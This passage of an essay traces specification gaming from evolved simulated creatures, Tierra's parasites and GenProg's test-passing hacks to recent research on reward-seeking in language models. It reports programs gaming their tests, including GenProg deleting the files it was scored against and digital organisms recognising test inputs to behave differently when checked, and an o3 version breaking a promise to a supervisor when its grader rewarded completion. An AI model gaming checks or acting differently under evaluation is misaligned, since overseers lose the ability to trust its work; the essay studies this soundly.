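where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and h is the length of the step. The energy should stay the same. If ωh is 0.01, it grows by only 0.01 per cent a step. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, it grows by 1 per cent a step and doubles in about 70 steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than this, but the sum makes it clear why fast twitching would pay better than slow paddling.

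The jumpers exploited an error in how the program handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, it flew into the air.

Lehman and colleagues say only that Sims patched these bugs, but his 1994 paper describes a more accurate method of calculating motion (Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg), which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. This probably stopped the twitching. The program also shortened a step if blocks would otherwise sink too far into each other, but the paper doesn't link this to the flying jumpers or mention either exploit. It warns generally that any bugs that leak energy, "or even round-off errors, will inevitably be discovered and exploited", and calls this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

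The problem continued with better software. In Taylor and Massey's system, some creatures moved so violently that the physics engine could no longer calculate their motion correctly, and their parts flew off in all directions. The researchers counted the engine's warnings, stopped testing any creature that caused too many, and checked for impossible speeds. In a later system for evolving soft-bodied robots, Nick Cheney and colleagues saved computing time by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. With the long steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected the contact, and the force that pushed them out again sent the creatures vibrating across the floor. Cheney's team raised the minimum size, changed how the time step was calculated, and added damping at the ground.

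### Tierra's parasites

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, thought a fixed fitness function was itself the problem. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) called simulations limited in this way "dead ended, not alive". His system, Tierra, had no fitness function. Its creatures were small self-copying programs that competed for processor time and for space in a shared memory of 60,000 instructions. Random mutations flipped bits in the memory and in new copies. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began to delete creatures, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

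Ray wrote the first creature himself, mainly to debug the simulator. This ancestor had 80 instructions and could only reproduce. It found its own beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and reserved that much memory for a daughter. It then called its copying code, which copied the program one instruction at a time, and gave the daughter a processor of its own.

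Ordinary machine code refers to places in memory by number, so almost any mutation breaks it. Ray instead borrowed an idea from molecular biology, where one molecule binds to another because their surfaces fit. In his "address by template", two kinds of do-nothing instruction serve as 0 and 1, and a jump followed by 0001 goes to the nearest place marked with the complement, 1110. The ancestor had the mark 1111 at its beginning, 1110 at its end and 1100 at the start of its copying code. Such marks took up 48 of its 80 instructions.

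Parasites arose from this system of marks. A one-bit mutation in instruction 42 changes the mark on the copying code from 1100 to 1110, which is the mark for the end of a creature. A creature with this mutation measures its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions into its daughter.

The daughter has no copying code, so it can't reproduce alone. But when it calls for the mark 1100, the search continues past the daughter's boundary, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If an ancestor lies within that range, the daughter's processor runs the ancestor's copying code. That processor still holds the daughter's address and length, so the code copies the daughter, producing another 45-instruction parasite. Ray had prevented creatures from writing to each other's memory, but they could still read and run the code in it.

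The parasite did not directly harm its host, but it had less code to copy, so it could multiply faster. When hosts became scarce, most parasites could no longer find copying code within range. Their failed searches counted as errors and moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts then recovered.

Some creatures of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, but a parasite of 51 instructions got round the resistance. Hyper-parasites then evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and loaded the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction. Later, creatures of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and a cheater of 27 instructions took over their processors as control passed between neighbours.

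Lehman and colleagues report that Ray expected to spend perhaps years adjusting Tierra before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time it ran without crashing. The parasites had no set objective to subvert, but they show that many loopholes remain without a fitness function, because selection can act on any feature of the environment that helps a creature leave more copies. Selection also favored efficiency. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that evolution made the copying algorithm up to 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. One improvement was loop unrolling, a standard programming trick that does more copying on each pass and so uses fewer instructions to repeat the loop.

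### PolyWorld's free births

Larry Yaeger of Apple built a richer world, PolyWorld, and described it in 1994 in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*. Its inhabitants had neural networks for brains and could see, eat, mate and fight. Every action used energy, and dead bodies became food. A fitness function rewarded eating, mating and moving until a population could sustain itself by breeding. After that, the only test was survival.

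In early versions of Larry Yaeger's PolyWorld simulation, parents didn't have to give any of their own energy to their young, so each birth created new energy. A type that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals" did well. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them and ate them when they died. Yaeger then made parents supply the energy for each birth, and the cannibals became rare, appearing only occasionally near the corners of the world.

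Yaeger concluded that the main advantage of staying put was a ready supply of mates. When he removed the food that dead bodies left behind, similar colonies still evolved. The common story that the species bred children in order to eat them is therefore mostly wrong. Letting parents give birth without losing energy was an accounting error in the simulated world, much like the energy leaks in Sims's physics.

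### Hillis's evolving tests

By then Danny Hillis, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had published a remedy for a related problem, in which solutions fit the test cases rather than the task. In 1990 he described evolving sorting networks, which are fixed series of comparisons. Each comparison looks at two positions in a list and swaps their contents if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort every possible list with as few comparisons as possible.

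A fixed test can make a faulty sorting network look correct. For example, a network that compares positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 sorts three numbers correctly from four of the six possible orders. It fails on 2, 3, 1 and on 3, 2, 1, because the smallest number starts in last place and can move forward only once. The network would pass a test that omitted those two orders, although a correct network needs a third comparison.

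Hillis evolved networks that sort lists of 16 numbers. The best network people had found used 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969. There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 numbers, but a network that sorts all 65,536 possible lists of zeros and ones will sort any list. Even that was too many tests to run on every network in every generation. When Hillis evolved the networks but not the tests, the best correct network used 65 comparisons. Most of the tests soon became too easy to distinguish good networks from better ones.

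Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a small set of lists to sort and shared a grid square with a network. The network gained fitness for each list it sorted correctly, and the parasite gained fitness for each list the network failed to sort. In the three-number example, the order 2, 3, 1 would spread among the tests until the two-comparison network lost its advantage. With evolving tests, his best network needed 61 comparisons, four fewer than before and one more than the human record. He had helped the search by starting the population with the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known networks.

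Evolving tests can find the cases that a solution gets wrong, but they can't correct a mistaken definition of success. Sorting has an exact definition, so Hillis didn't face that difficulty. Sims did, in a second project from 1994 in which pairs of creatures competed for a cube. If a creature and its opponent finished at distances d₁ and d₂ from the cube, the creature scored

1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

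A creature 1 metre from the cube would score 1.5, and an opponent 3 metres from it would score 0.5. The opponents evolved as well, so each creature's task kept changing. But a tall creature could reach the cube by falling on it, whatever its opponent did. Sims again let each body collapse before the contest. He also started the creatures behind sloping planes, so taller ones had to begin further back.

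## Who treated these loopholes as a safety problem, then and later?

Most researchers of the early 1990s treated a loophole as a bug. They fixed it, ran the experiment again and told colleagues the story. Sims's 1994 paper covers the falling creatures in two sentences, one on the problem and one on the fix. Lehman and colleagues suggest that little else reached print because papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, and most of these surprises were irrelevant to the research question or got in the way of answering it. They also suggest that many scientists thought surprise too subjective to report.

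A few authors did write about danger, but they feared that evolving code would escape or that someone would build it for war. Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer, a program simulating a computer on a real machine. His most urgent reason was that evolution in real machine code might produce viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate because their genotypes kept changing. On a virtual computer, the evolving programs were only data, no more dangerous than a text file. Ray admitted that the danger might never arise, since almost any mutation breaks a program in real machine code.

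But researchers in artificial life wanted to overcome that brittleness. Ray quoted Farmer and Belin's essay *Artificial Life* (1990), which called making self-copying patterns robust enough to evolve "probably the central problem in the study of artificial life". He tried to do this in Tierra by designing an instruction set that tolerated mutations. As researchers made it easier for code to evolve, they had to rely more on confining it.

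Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, wrote the essay for Murray Gell-Mann's sixtieth birthday. They expected artificial organisms that reproduce and evolve to emerge within fifty to a hundred years, with effects that could be larger than those of nuclear weapons. In a simulation called VENUS, self-copying programs ran in a specialised environment with no way into the computer's operating system, and Farmer and Belin wrote that all responsible researchers in the field already took this precaution. They had in mind a recent case of uncontained code, a program that spread across the ARPA network in 1988 and halted computing at many universities and national laboratories.

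Farmer and Belin's most frightening scenario was self-reproducing war machines that people might be unable to dismantle even if everyone agreed to. They hoped that treaties would prevent this and that makers would give artificial organisms good "innate drives" at the outset. They assumed that bad outcomes would come mainly from bad purposes. The essay comes closest to Sims's problem in a passing remark about pigs that scientists had engineered for better meat, which turned out to have severe health problems. Holland was one of five people they thanked for comments, so he had evidently seen the argument.

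Sims ended his 1994 paper by suggesting that a control system capable of intelligent behaviour might be "a complex mess beyond our understanding". This was a point in favour of evolution, which could produce such a system without anyone designing it. He also warned in the paper that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak in the simulator. Sims didn't connect the two remarks, which together describe a system that exploits every flaw in its test and that nobody understands.

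### Collecting the stories

The connection to safety came much later. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic led the 2018 collection. They asked digital evolution mailing lists for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose what they called a "greatest hits". The final version, published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, has 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories are first-hand.

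| Category | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewarded something other than the goal | Sims's falling towers |
| Unintended debugging | Candidates exploited a bug in software or hardware | Sims's twitching swimmers |
| Exceeded expectations | Evolution found a valid solution that nobody had foreseen | A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
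| Convergence with biology | The results resembled something in nature | Tierra's parasites |

In their closing discussion, Lehman and colleagues link misspecified fitness functions to AI safety, where researchers worry about reward functions that look sensible but produce perverse results. They advise anyone designing an experiment to look for ways to exploit it, as an adversary would. They say experienced researchers get better at this but still get comical results from new simulations.

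Few of the cases date from before 1996. Apart from Sims's creatures and Tierra, the main early one is "bloat" in genetic programming, in which evolved programs kept growing and much of the new code did nothing. No fitness function rewarded the useless code, but it spread because it made random changes less likely to hit a program's working parts. If a program has ten working parts and ten useless ones, a random change hits a working part half the time, but with ninety useless parts it does so only a tenth of the time. Bloated parents were therefore more likely to have offspring as good as themselves. The useless code eventually made the search extremely slow.

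One of the collection's best-known cases came later, in the 1990s, when Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on quirks of that chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because they had been affecting the rest through subtle electromagnetic coupling.

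The other case is GenProg, which uses genetic programming to repair faulty software. Its fitness function counts how many tests a repaired program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

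A correct sorting program must put the numbers in order and return the same numbers it received. Hillis never needed to test the second requirement, because his sorting networks could only swap numbers and so couldn't lose any. GenProg could rewrite the program, and the tests checked only the order.

In another experiment, GenProg scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct output in stored files. One program deleted the files, after which it and its peers received perfect scores even though they were all still broken. When a different project limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

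### Specification gaming

AI safety researchers had begun collecting such stories before 2018. Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly* (2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, included a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing and a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball, so it stayed beside the ball and vibrated. Sims's creatures came up only in the comments, where a reader vaguely recalled that the winners had grown very tall and fallen over. When the 2018 collection appeared, Armstrong drew attention to it in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, stressing that these were things existing agents had done, not theories about a future superintelligence.

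In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, merged several such lists into one with 30 entries. She included only behaviour that was clearly a hack and left out solutions that were merely poor. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, has separate entries for Sims's falling, twitching and clapping creatures, and also includes PolyWorld's cannibals, Thompson's circuit and GenProg.

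It also has two entries from the early 1980s about Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat. Eurisko worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each a number for its worth. One new heuristic looked for the most valuable concepts and listed itself as their creator, which kept raising its worth. Eurisko also won a war-game tournament two years in a row by exploiting loopholes in the rules, for example by fielding a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. Armstrong's post quotes an account that mentions "mutant" heuristics, but Eurisko wasn't a genetic algorithm. It used existing heuristics to propose new ones, whereas a genetic algorithm relies on random mutation and crossover. Eurisko's behaviour shows that programs that don't use evolution can exploit loopholes too, but it isn't evidence about evolutionary computation.

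The list is not always reliable. It repeats the mostly mistaken story that PolyWorld's cannibals mated in order to eat their children. It also cites Sims's 1994 paper as the original source for the twitching swimmers and the flying jumpers, but the paper describes neither.

Two years later Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, defined the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By then the list had about 60 examples. They pointed out that a loophole can be a good sign in a test of a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find new ways to raise its score, but that it becomes a problem when someone wants the task done. They placed brilliant solutions and cheats on a spectrum, with no objective test to separate them.

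Thompson's circuit is hard to classify. Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, while Krakovna lists it as specification gaming. It would be good enough for someone who needed one working circuit in that room, but not for a manufacturer.

Krakovna and colleagues also explain why simulator bugs matter outside simulators. Sims's twitching swimmers exploited a false assumption about how accurately his program calculated motion. The designer of a real traffic-routing system also makes assumptions, often unknowingly, such as that the software has no security holes. Another common assumption is that a system can't alter its own objective. This is true in a sealed simulation but not for a program that can reach the files used to score it, as GenProg's deletions had already shown.

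### How much can anecdotes prove?

None of these collections gives a failure rate. Lehman and colleagues chose from stories that people volunteered, and nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unreported. They think the most common kind of surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but they leave measuring this to a future survey.

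Stories also change as people retell them. Readers of Armstrong's post wondered whether the story of a neural network that learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks was an urban legend. One of them checked another story, about a video game whose computer-controlled ships acquired extremely powerful weapons, and concluded that a networking bug, not learning, was the cause. The 2018 collection is stronger evidence because it relies largely on the people who ran the experiments, though some of them were recalling events from decades earlier.

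A more serious objection is that the repairs usually worked. GenProg produced correct programs once its users changed the fitness function or banned certain behaviours. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a designer can make cheating harder than doing the job without closing every loophole, and that this is enough. This fits Sims's creatures, which fell over because falling was easier to evolve than walking. The argument is less reassuring when the search is stronger. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so a score that was safe with one algorithm may fail with a better one.

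Fixing a loophole didn't always work, either. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. The best-scoring result put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the algorithm found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

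Every repair also depended on someone noticing the problem. Robert Feldt, who was evolving a controller to stop aircraft on a carrier, became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. These solutions applied forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero. Marc Schoenauer's team was evolving maps of underground rock from the echoes of explosions, and was delighted with the high scores until an expert said that nobody with the smallest experience of seismic data could accept the maps. A wrong map that looked plausible might have gone unnoticed. Krakovna found that people shown one loophole tend to say the designer could simply close it, and that this reply is harder to defend when they are shown fifty.

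An evolved body, such as the falling tower, has no intent to cheat. The definition of specification gaming doesn't require intent, since it only compares the behaviour with the designer's aim. But intent, or something like it, would make a practical difference. Sims's creatures couldn't look for a new loophole once he had closed one, so only further mutation and selection could find it.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms are harder to classify. They behaved differently when tested, though nothing suggests that they had any general notion of a test. To study how they coped with harmful mutations, Ofria tried to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. His system paused at every mutation, tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady, then began to climb. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved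 to recognise them and stop replicating. Ofria randomised the inputs, but the organisms then did the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and still replicated faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

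### From evolved programs to trained networks

Developers now train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader scores the model's answers, and each training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that part of the mathematics of selection carries over exactly. They treat the model's possible answers as a population. For each answer, ω is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and s measures how strongly it shows some trait. Then

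change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which Altenberg applied to genetic algorithms in 1995. The covariance is the effect of selection, and is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. The other term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, and is zero for any trait that one can judge from the question and answer alone.

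Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, and half of a model's answers are correct. The model agrees with the user's hint in 80 per cent of its correct answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, so it agrees half the time. If a training step makes each correct answer 20 per cent more likely and each wrong one 20 per cent less likely, agreement rises from 50 to 56 per cent, although the grader does not reward agreement. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Useless zeros spread in a similar way on the Royal Road, alongside completed blocks.

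They tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, and the hints were right 10 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

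The comparison between genetic algorithms and language model training has limits. Deleting one candidate in a genetic algorithm doesn't change the others, but a language model's answers all come from the same network, so rewarding one answer can change how the model responds to questions nobody has scored. Mutation doesn't depend on the score, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores to adjust the network. Sims could also start a fresh population after each repair, while a language model carries what it has learned from one training task into the next.

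Unlike a falling tower, a language model can also represent the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such a model is hard to detect because it acts like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The team therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

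The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Across 14 coding tests where the documents conflicted on style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the strength of the trend varied. This is good evidence that more reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to its grader, but it may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

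Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader wants helps in many different tasks, while a trick such as falling over works in only one. *Physics of RL* shows in a simplified mathematical model that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate, even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

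If varied training does favour reward-seeking, fixing loopholes will be less reliable than it was for Sims. He let each body collapse before the test, which removed the reward for being tall, so later creatures had to move in some other way. Correcting the grader of a reward-seeking model might only teach the model what that grader now rewards, and leave it just as ready to pursue whatever the next grader rewards.
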